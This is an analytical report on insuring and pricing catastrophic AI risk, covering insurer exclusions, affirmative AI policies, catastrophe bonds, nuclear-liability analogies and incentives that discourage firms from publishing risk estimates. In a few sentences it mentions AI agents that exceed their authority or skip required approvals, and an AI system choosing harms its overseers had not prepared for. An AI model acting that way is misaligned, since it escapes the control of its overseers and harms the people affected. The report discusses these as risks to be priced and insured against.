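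OpenAI's customers bear much of the remaining risk. OpenAI's standard business terms, quoted by CSIS, cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under those terms, a customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $50 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000. OpenAI's promise to cover copyright claims against customers is an exception, but it doesn't extend to injuries, discrimination or cyberattacks. The cap doesn't bind people who never signed the contract.

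### Exclusions and silent cover

Customers' own insurers may not pay either. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation could be enough to remove cover. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (Crawford, 2026, *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*), which seems broad enough to include a spam filter.

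Many other insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Two narrower versions remove only part of this cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

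Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The 2,369 figure is the most widely quoted count of exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes it as filings for general liability policies, but the original count also includes umbrella, business-package and professional policies.

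None of these numbers counts policies. Insurers file separately in each state, so one exclusion can produce dozens of records, and a single record may apply to thousands of customers or to none. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes an analyst who expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon, but AIG said it had no current plans to use its own.

Exclusions can leave a gap in coverage even when a company has several policies. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, citing CNBC, reports that cyber insurance usually excludes physical injury because general liability insurance normally covers it. If a company's chatbot gives a customer dangerous instructions and the customer is hurt, the cyber insurer can refuse the claim. If the general liability policy has the broad ISO exclusion, that insurer can refuse too, leaving the company to pay.

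Policies that don't mention AI may still pay for AI losses. This is called silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, which insurers mostly haven't charged for. The report is by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

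According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re agrees that general liability insurers don't currently model or price AI risks. Their premiums therefore don't reflect how dangerous AI is. Customers also can't be sure what their policies cover. CSIS gives the example of cyber policies that cover the actions of a "user". If the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer could argue that an AI agent is neither.

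### Policies that name AI

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which explicitly insures against AI losses. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. The table combines CSIS's descriptions with a National Law Review account of Cowbell's new policy.

| Seller | What the policy responds to | Limit or condition |
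|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model's accuracy or error rate becomes worse than an agreed level | Sold since 2018 |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Losses involving AI agents | Up to $50 million, for agents certified against AIUC's own standard |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | Only claims made during the policy period |
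| AXA XL | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |
| Cowbell | Agents that exceed their authority, skip a required approval, expose data or produce unsafe output | For small and medium-sized US businesses, from January 2027 |

Munich Re's policy is the easiest to price. Suppose a bank and Munich Re agree that a model should classify 95% of documents correctly. If its accuracy falls to 91%, Munich Re pays, whether or not anyone sues. The model may process thousands of documents a day, so Munich Re can measure its error rate before setting a price and check it afterwards. Insurers can't do this for disasters that happen once in a century, because they have too few cases to measure.

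The price of affirmative cover can be used to estimate how likely an insurer thinks smaller accidents are. If a business paid $500,000 a year for a $50 million limit and 30% went on expenses, at most $350,000 would be left for claims, so the insurer must expect to pay the full limit in fewer than 0.7% of years. The price can't be used to estimate how likely losses above the limit are, because the insurer would pay $50 million for either a $50 million accident or a $300 billion disaster.

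Bloomberg Law warns that the definitions in these policies can leave gaps. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, so a company that switched to a newer model halfway through the year might lose its cover without noticing. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. An insurer could apply that exclusion to almost any large language model, since Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control what their models do. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, mostly using insurers' public descriptions. It cautions that an insurer may not pay a claim for a danger even if its product page names that danger.

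### Self-insurance and captives

A developer that can't buy enough insurance has to keep the risk. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* adds that OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance. Anthropic was already using its own money for part of the Bartz settlement.

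Developers can also set up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. CSIS writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and online-platform risks. A captive has to keep capital for claims and can buy reinsurance.

Suppose a developer faces a possible $200 million loss and either buys full cover for $5 million a year, self-insures, or pays the same premium to a captive. Its group accounts, which combine the parent company with its subsidiaries, would show:

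| | A year without a loss | A year with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside insurer | $5 million cost | $200 million loss, mostly offset by the insurance payment |
| Self-insurance | No cost | $200 million loss |
| Captive | No cost except for running it | $200 million loss |

The captive's premium cancels out in the group accounts because it is an expense for the parent and income for the captive. If the captive paid an outside reinsurer $2 million to take on part of the risk, the $2 million would appear as a cost. Without reinsurance, an investor can't tell from the group accounts whether a developer has a captive or has made no arrangements at all.

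For the victims, a captive is somewhat better than a promise to pay out of general funds, because the developer can less easily spend the money on other things, such as computers. But a captive holds only what its parent company has put in. Both arrangements work worst in a severe accident, when a developer could lose customers and struggle to raise money just as claims arrived. OpenAI had raised about $60 billion from investors by October 2025, which would have covered a fifth of a $300 billion disaster, and it needed much of that money for other things.

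### Which AI risks are insurable

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, tries to separate the AI risks that insurers can cover from those they can't in *Understanding AI risk* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises his findings. He considers operational errors insurable if they have clear causes and limited losses, along with some liability claims and cyberattacks that use AI. He considers it much harder to insure failures that affect many organisations at once, losses for which nobody is clearly responsible, and extreme events with few precedents.

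The losses that insurers are least able to price include those from rare, severe failures, which may not appear in a developer's accounts for years.

Eling also examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, in which the number of cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year. At those rates, the number doubles every 1.4 to 2.7 years. Like the MIT counts, these figures partly reflect wider use, more reporting and changes in what the databases include, so Eling warns against treating them as estimates of losses.

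In the OECD's database, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This doesn't prove that oversight halves the danger, because the database contains only reported incidents and unsupervised systems may do different work, such as driving vehicles.

Eling recommends narrow policies with low limits, prices that draw on disaster scenarios, and checks on how customers test and supervise their models. Insurers who follow this advice could gather data without risking bankruptcy, but their policies would leave the largest losses with developers and the public.

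### Whether insurers' retreat slows adoption

CSIS argues that insurance exclusions will slow the spread of AI because many businesses can't do what they can't insure. Its main example is the sanctions of 2012, when the United States and Europe cut Iranian oil shipments by denying tankers the liability insurance that most large ports required for entry. CSIS fears that insurers are becoming regulators of AI by withdrawing cover, when they could offer it to businesses that meet certain safety standards.

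The CSIS paper relies partly on a 2025 Geneva Association assessment of generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability. Generative AI failed three outright and had difficulty with five more. CSIS consistently lists the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information among the three failures, but in one place it gives the third as the frequency of losses and in another as their average size. Its proposals include a national incident database, licensed organisations to verify AI systems, and a government backstop for the largest losses. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the proposal for these organisations, sponsored the paper.

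The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, cited by CSIS, argue that worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies are already paying some claims and a specialised market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature, though, and Trades Coverage found no standard product that would replace the cover contractors now lose to AI exclusions.

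The evidence so far doesn't show a slowdown. Exclusions began taking effect in January 2026, yet Anthropic earned more revenue in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. But insurers can normally add an exclusion only when a policy comes up for renewal, and some that have permission to add one haven't. The tanker comparison is also imperfect, because ports turned away uninsured ships, while a business can use an AI model without insurance unless its customers or lenders insist on cover.

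### High danger or missing data

An insurer's refusal to cover AI may be a sign that it considers AI dangerous. AIG gave some support for this reading when it told regulators that claims involving generative AI would probably increase. Insurers also have money at stake, so they have more reason than most commentators to think carefully about the risk.

Most of the evidence better fits the explanation that insurers lack data on AI risks. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 people there in 2025 and found that most of their answers about AI relied on opinion. The insurer Mosaic called AI too much of a "black box", according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025). The breadth of Berkley's exclusion also suggests a lack of data, because an insurer that knew which systems were dangerous could exclude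 only those and keep collecting premiums on low-risk ones such as spam filters.

New AI models also make old claims data less useful. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re calculates that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from over two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Most past cyber claims come from years when attackers took longer to exploit flaws. Gallagher Re adds that underwriters can't properly evaluate a model such as Anthropic's Mythos when access to it is restricted, so they have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

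Insurers may also refuse to cover a disaster that they understand well and consider unlikely. An insurer might be unable to pay for a disaster that cost $300 billion and struck many customers at once, even if everyone agreed that its yearly chance was one in 10,000. Insurers sell $50 million policies but offer little above that, which suggests that they worry at least as much about the size and correlation of losses as about their frequency.

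A refusal should therefore change an outsider's view of the risk only slightly. Suppose an investor thinks a developer's risk is equally likely to be high or low, and that insurers would refuse full cover 95% of the time if it were high and 80% if it were low. After a refusal, the investor should put the chance of a high risk at 54%, up from 50%. A refusal would be more informative if the insurer had full access to developers' tests and incident records and had offered another developer cover on the same terms.

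## Methods for pricing an AI catastrophe that has not happened

Insurers have no past claims from which to price a severe AI accident. They once had the same problem with nuclear accidents and large terrorist attacks, and several researchers want to adapt the solutions from those fields to AI. Each pricing method needs a substitute for the missing claims, and the substitute is usually its weakest part.

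### Imagined disasters and a model of jumps

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a five-step procedure that combines written scenarios with underwriting, the work of estimating what a risk will cost an insurer.

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government body, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is in a given period and what it would cost.
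3. The underwriters also update their estimates for any events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into one expected loss.
5. It publishes the account and the figures, then starts again with a new catastrophe.

The scenarios have to be specific. Carpenter and colleagues model theirs on a US Treasury exercise in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. With those details, an insurer can look up which of its customers are downwind. In their own AI example, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a poison and leaves it in New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people.

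The mathematics treats a catastrophe as a sudden jump in losses. For one kind of risk, the running total of gains and losses at time t is

X(t) = at + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

The term *at* is a steady trend, and σw(t) adds small random movements around it. The method estimates only the part in brackets, which is the total loss described earlier, from N(t) catastrophes costing Z each. If λ is the average number of events a year and ξ is their average cost, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. The agency adds this up over every kind of event that has happened or somebody has imagined.

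The following figures are invented.

| Event | Events per year (λ) | Average cost (ξ) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by agents, already seen | 2 | $50 million | $0.1 billion |
| Week-long failure of a cloud provider, imagined | 0.01 | $40 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Attack on a power grid, imagined | 0.002 | $150 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Release of an engineered pathogen, imagined | 0.0002 | $2 trillion | $0.4 billion |
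| Total | | | $1.2 billion |

An analyst who relies only on past events would report $0.1 billion. One who skips the exercise but still thinks of a share π of the imagined risks would underestimate the total by (1 − π) × λ × ξ for each risk. If π is 20%, she misses $0.88 billion and reports $0.32 billion.

The agency can also use a scenario to price a safeguard if the scenario includes a point where somebody could have stopped the disaster. If screening requests to a model halved the chance of the pathogen attack, the screening would be worth $0.2 billion a year.

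### Why the writers do not set the odds

Someone who has spent weeks writing a disaster scenario may come to think it likely. Suppose the people who wrote the pathogen scenario also set its probability, and chose one in 500 a year instead of one in 5,000. The expected loss from that event would rise to $4 billion and the total to $4.8 billion. A regulator who had decided to delay new models when expected losses exceeded $3 billion would then delay them because of that one scenario. Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers and underwriters independent so that the underwriters can read each scenario sceptically and give it a low probability if it deserves one.

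The separation helps less if the underwriters are frightened too. In that case, according to the paper, an analyst who never did the exercise could end up closer to the truth. The paper's more hopeful result assumes that underwriters' errors about probability shrink as the imagined disaster gets larger, which is doubtful because they have the least experience of the largest disasters. Psychologists have also found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it. A bomb on a particular corner at a particular hour has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriters have to estimate the probability of the whole class of attacks the story represents.

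The model's weakest assumption is that underwriters' errors about cost average out to zero. An insurer that underestimates hurricane losses soon receives more claims than it expected and corrects its prices, but underwriters could misjudge an AI catastrophe in the same direction for decades without finding out. The model also requires the average loss to be finite, and some published estimates for cyber losses suggest it might not be.

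Catastrophes in the model occur independently of one another, but one newly discovered flaw could set off a series of attacks. An AI system trying to cause harm might choose something its overseers had not prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, even though their procedure depends on publishing them. The total excludes disasters that nobody has imagined, and the researchers warn that a long list of scenarios could make an analyst overconfident that few remain.

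### Copying the Treasury's terrorism exercise

The Atlanta car bomb scenario comes from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002 after insurers withdrew from terrorism cover. The federal government shares the largest losses with insurers, and the Treasury has collected data from them every year since 2016. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

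Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a scenario. In the 2026 version, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The scenario includes the coordinates of the crash and assumes that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Insurers then estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injuries, and how much of those losses the government would cover. An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums and a $2 billion loss would bear the first $200 million, and the government would pay 80% of the rest, or $1.44 billion. A contractor adds up the estimates and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

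All but small insurers have had to take part in the programme since 2017, and at least 90% respond. More than 700 companies took part that year, according to an estimate that Carpenter and colleagues cite, while a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London had 57 participants in 2023. In one scenario the programme modelled, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, which is less than Anthropic's average hourly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

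The exercise estimates what an attack would cost but not how likely it is, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened. In the jump model, this means estimating ξ but not λ. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes, but insurers can do that only if somebody asks them how plausible each catastrophe is, so an AI version of the exercise would need to include that question.

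Insurers also report only their own losses. An insurer that excluded generative AI from all its policies could truthfully report no losses from an AI disaster that cost its customers billions. Even without exclusions, much of the damage would be uninsured. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the total cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for deaths and destroyed property. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers and lost business.

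A further objection is that an AI catastrophe could spread across countries and industries, while the terrorism scenarios are mostly local. Carpenter and colleagues reply that an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological attack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already know how to estimate, and that terrorism seemed uninsurable in late 2001. This is convincing for a single attack, but less so for a chain of failures in which each makes the next more likely.

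### A $500 million catastrophe bond

A market price could provide the missing estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. A catastrophe bond transfers a disaster risk to investors, who lose their money if the disaster happens and earn high interest if it doesn't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds.

Suppose a developer wants $500 million of protection. It sets up a separate company, which sells investors a $500 million bond and keeps the money in safe assets such as government debt. The investors receive the interest on those assets plus a spread of 6% a year, which the developer pays. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the company releases the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond matures.

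If the chance of the catastrophe is 1% a year and it would wipe out the whole bond, the yearly sums are:

- spread paid by the developer: 6% × $500 million = $30 million
- investors' expected loss: 1% × $500 million = $5 million
- investors' expected gain above safe interest: $25 million, or 5% of their money

The developer therefore pays six times the expected loss, compared with about 1.6 times for the business with a 1% risk in the earlier insurance example. Bonds cost more partly because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. The insurer in that example sold $50 billion of independent policies but needed only $950 million, enough for 19 claims. Bonds for the same policies would tie up the whole $50 billion. Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* quotes a lawyer who makes this point about insuring data centres and doubts that bonds could provide all the cover needed.

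As with Anthropic's existing bonds, the spread alone would not show the probability of a catastrophe. If investors wanted twice their expected loss, a 6% spread would imply a 3% chance. Spreads also change when the danger hardly does. Ordinary catastrophe bonds, which mostly cover storms and earthquakes, paid about 11% above US government debt in early 2023 and about 6.5% in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking*. Issuers could pay less because more investors wanted the bonds, not because hurricanes had become 40% less dangerous.

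A 6% spread may be too low for a new and poorly understood risk. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% and a total spread of 10% to 14%, which would cost the developer $50 million to $70 million a year for the same bond. It doesn't derive the 2% from data. It estimates the size of the market from what developers might spend, not from how much damage a catastrophe would do. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, those spreads would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds.

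### Who decides that a catastrophe has happened

The weakest part of an AI catastrophe bond is its trigger, the event that releases the money. For an earthquake bond, the trigger can be a magnitude that a public agency measures within minutes. No such agency exists for AI, and AI Frontiers describes three alternatives.

| Trigger | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages against the developer | Follows the developer's actual liability | Can take years, while victims wait and investors can't get their money back |
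| A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast | Someone has to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe |
| AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total | Avoids arguing over which company was to blame | One developer's failure can trigger payment for all of them, and nobody compiles a reliable total |

The evidence for a measurable trigger, which sounds like the most objective kind, would usually be in the developer's own computer logs. The developer would collect $500 million by declaring a catastrophe but might face lawsuits and a ban for admitting to one. Investors would therefore want an independent party to have access to the logs. AI Frontiers suggests a mixed design in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

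Badly chosen triggers have delayed payouts before. The World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds could not pay until at least twelve weeks after an outbreak began, and payment also depended on deaths and the rate of spread. The bonds and some related contracts paid about $196 million for Covid-19 in spring 2020, after the virus had reached most of the world.

### Who would buy the bonds

Hedge funds and specialist insurance funds buy most catastrophe bonds, and Bloomberg reports that endowments, wealthy families and life insurers have joined them. One attraction is that hurricanes rarely coincide with stock-market crashes. An AI catastrophe would probably coincide with one, because AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. An investor who owned both the index and the bond would then lose on both. AI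 Frontiers suggests combining the bond with a bet against technology shares, but that bet loses money while the shares keep rising.

Investors are already taking on more familiar AI-related risks. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reported in April 2026 that insurers were considering bonds of up to $1 billion for data centres, mainly to cover earthquakes and hurricanes. Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk* describes a fund that expects to return more than 15% a year for sharing insurers' data-centre risks. Neither product covers harm that a model might cause. The 15% is a target total return, so it isn't directly comparable with a spread, but it suggests that investors want high returns even for taking on the risks of buildings that engineers can inspect.

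AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought AI catastrophe bonds at a plausible price, that would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers assumed. It might be, but buyers could also stay away because the bonds' trigger for payout was vague or because they already owned too many technology shares. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* says there is so little evidence that neither buyers nor sellers know how to set a price.

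### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American utilities would not build nuclear power stations unless somebody limited what an accident could cost them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which now divides the cost of an accident into layers.

1. The operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess. Since October 2023, each has owed up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident. With about 94 reactors, that comes to nearly $15 billion, before a 5% surcharge for legal costs.
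3. The industry's liability stops there, at roughly $15.4 billion. For damage above the cap, the act commits Congress to consider further compensation but guarantees no particular sum.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the shared layer at about $13 billion, a figure that appears to predate the 2023 increase. It describes the government as covering the third layer.

In the American system of nuclear liability insurance, only the first $500 million of cover is priced in advance. Operators pay nothing into the shared layer until an accident happens, and then no more than about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The arrangement depends on the surviving operators still earning money, but in Japan nearly all reactors shut down for years after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The Japanese government later put the cost of that accident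 at about $190 billion, or twelve times the American cap.

The shared layer would be harder to copy for AI because there are so few frontier developers. To raise $15 billion, five of them would have to promise $3 billion each. If the one that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each, possibly just as customers and regulators were turning against the whole industry.

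### Trout's version for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts the nuclear rules to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences. These are events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The law would define them by cost, type of technical failure, kind of weapon or what they damaged. His scheme has four parts:

- Liability is strict, so victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless.
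- It is exclusive, so victims can sue only the developer, and insurers don't have to cover suppliers and customers for the same accident.
- It has a cap, which keeps premiums affordable.
- Developers must carry insurance for it.

Trout expects insurers to price cover for AI catastrophes by modelling how accidents happen, as nuclear insurers do. AI insurers would probably also pool their money, which would reduce competition but let them share the cost of the modelling.

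His second reason for making insurance compulsory is that, when nobody knows how large a risk is, the developers that underestimate it most will tend to move fastest and win the market. A compulsory premium makes even those developers pay every year for an uncertain future loss.

### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy because victims or taxpayers bear damage above the cap that utilities would otherwise have to pay for or insure against. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. A cap set well above that limit, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, makes developers bear more of the cost than they would with unlimited liability and no insurance.

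The argument depends on the size of the cap. Take the risky firm from the earlier example, which has a 1% yearly chance of a $300 billion disaster and could pay at most $60 billion from its own funds. Ignoring insurers' costs and profits:

| Rule | Most that the firm and its insurers pay | Expected cost to the firm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | $60 billion | $0.6 billion |
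| Cap of $200 billion, fully insured | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| Cap of $20 billion, fully insured | $20 billion | $0.2 billion |

Trout's argument holds for a $200 billion cap, though even then other people would bear $1 billion of the $3 billion expected loss. The critics are right about a $20 billion cap, because the firm would pay a third of what it would pay without a cap.

Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would mainly cause developers to do less, without making them much more careful. But developers may be right to do less of an activity if its expected damage exceeds its benefits. He also argues that AI's benefits to the rest of society justify keeping premiums affordable, which is close to saying that AI deserves a subsidy.

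Measuring the subsidy requires an estimate of the probability of an accident. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the value of the nuclear liability cap at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules then in force. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net profit. This is weak evidence against a subsidy, since AIG's swaps were also profitable until it had to cover large losses.

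### Where private money runs out

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author is also Trout, estimates that private insurers could just about handle AI catastrophes costing "the low tens of billions". For larger losses, it forecasts that governments would provide most of the cover. According to the paper, insurers could offer businesses policies worth billions by 2030, but only if they first share incident data and agree on standards.

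Insurers do not currently sell cover close to the size of the largest AI developers' potential liabilities. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, specialist insurers put those liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The liability estimate and the claim about demand both come from people who sell AI insurance.

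| Source of money | Size |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's largest policy for AI errors | $50 million |
| First AI catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers proposes them | $350 million to $500 million |
| Nuclear insurance for one site | $500 million |
| Shared nuclear layer | nearly $15 billion |
| Private capacity for one AI catastrophe, in Trout and his co-authors' estimate | low tens of billions |
| All catastrophe bonds for all disasters, 2026 | about $70 billion |
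| Disaster in the example | $300 billion |

These sizes are a problem for Trout's scheme. His argument that a cap is not a subsidy holds only if insurance covers much more than a developer could pay itself, and Anthropic alone had nearly $150 billion available in September 2026. If private insurers can supply only $20 billion or $30 billion, a government would have to provide the rest, and that cover would itself be a subsidy unless the government charged a realistic premium.

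### A price range that a developer could publish

These methods can produce a price range with stated assumptions, but not a single reliable price. Suppose insurers estimate that a week-long cloud failure caused by an AI agent would cost $20 billion to $60 billion, and underwriters put its yearly chance between one in 1,000 and one in 30. The expected loss is then between $20 million and $2 billion a year. The assumptions would include how quickly service returned, whether uninsured losses counted, and whether one failure made another more likely.

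A hundredfold range is too wide for setting a premium, but an investor could compare it with a developer's profit, which isn't possible with a rating such as "low". Better evidence about probability could narrow the range far more than another exercise that asked only about costs, because the probability is uncertain by a factor of about 33 and the cost by only a factor of three.

There appears to be no public report of a frontier developer issuing a catastrophe bond against its own models' failures or publishing a scenario with both a probability and a cost. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, which summarises reporting by Axios, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately rehearsing for the political backlash after a catastrophic AI event. OpenAI said that its exercises cover many scenarios and that it doesn't consider them inevitable.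 Amodei has publicly warned that a swarm of agents could do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", but Entrepreneur gives no probability from him for that event, and a security executive it quotes calls the idea "far-fetched".

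## How incentives shape what is reported

A developer that published a price range for its own disaster risk would bear most of the cost, while others would get most of the benefit. The same is true of preventing the disaster, a problem economists have studied since the 1980s.

### A worthwhile precaution that a firm declines

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled accidents in which the party at fault has assets worth less than the harm it might do. Such a party takes too little care because it gains nothing from preventing damage it couldn't pay for.

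Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1,000 billion harm from 0.5% to 0.1%. The expected harm falls from $5 billion a year to $1 billion. Society saves $4 billion for $2 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. The developer, however, counts only its own expected saving:

saving = q × (0.5% − 0.1%) × (the harm or the most the firm can lose, whichever is smaller)

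Here q is the chance that a court holds the firm liable if the disaster happens.

| Whose saving | Most it can lose | Chance of being held liable | Expected saving per year | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1,000 billion | does not apply | $4 billion | Yes |
| Smaller firm | $130 billion | 100% | $0.52 billion | No |
| Larger firm | $1,500 billion | 100% | $4 billion | Yes |
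| Larger firm | $1,500 billion | 20% | $0.8 billion | No |

The two firms refuse for different reasons. The smaller firm can't pay, while the larger one can but expects to escape liability four times out of five, perhaps because nobody could prove which model caused the harm. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that scholars had used "judgment proof" for both problems, and propose separating them. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

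The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the disaster happened anyway. By taking it, the smaller firm would save its whole expected liability, 0.5% × $130 billion = $0.65 billion, which is still less than the precaution costs. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $400 billion to lose, compared with $500 billion under strict liability. A negligence rule also requires courts to know what a careful developer would have done, which is hard while developers themselves disagree.

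The smaller firm has little reason to buy full insurance either. A fair premium would be $5 billion a year, while the uninsured risk costs the firm only $0.65 billion a year.

Anthropic resembles either firm, depending on how one measures what it could lose. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, while its offering price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The larger figure is a better guide to how much care shareholders should want, because a ruinous court judgment would make their shares worthless. But victims could not collect $1.5 trillion, because most of that value is profit that investors expect in the future, which would vanish if the company could no longer sell its models.

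A disaster can also reduce a valuable company's worth without any lawsuit. If the disaster drove away customers and halved the larger firm's value, the precaution would save shareholders 0.4% × $750 billion = $3 billion a year. The judgment-proof argument is therefore weaker for a very valuable developer, provided that customers can tell whose model caused the disaster.

### Why companies avoid writing down a number

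A written estimate of a danger can become evidence against the company that wrote it. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 a death, divided by 41 million cars, and got a cost of about $2.40 a car. In 1999 lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu showed his memo to a Los Angeles jury, which awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge reduced that to about $1.1 billion. The economist Kip Viscusi later gave hypothetical car-safety cases to several hundred people eligible for jury service. A careful company would weigh costs against lives before making its decision, but they tended to punish a company more if it had done so.

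Cybersecurity is a closer parallel. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who handle data breaches and reported in 2023 that lawyers often take charge of the investigation to keep its findings confidential in court. Some lawyers tell the technical investigators not to write a report at all. This protects the company, but the company and its insurers learn less about what went wrong.

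An AI developer's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague risk estimates. A memo that put the risk of a severe accident at 0.3% a year would be much more useful to a plaintiff than one that called the risk "low". The new state laws strengthen this incentive slightly, because they require a developer to summarise its assessments of internal risk but do not require any particular estimate. However, a developer that had never assessed an obvious danger would look careless in court, so its lawyers also have some reason to want such dangers assessed.

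Companies have less to lose from broad warnings, which also protect them if investors sue. In the Fortune commentary *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Securities law requires only the prospectus for investors, so Anthropic's focus on their risks is unsurprising.

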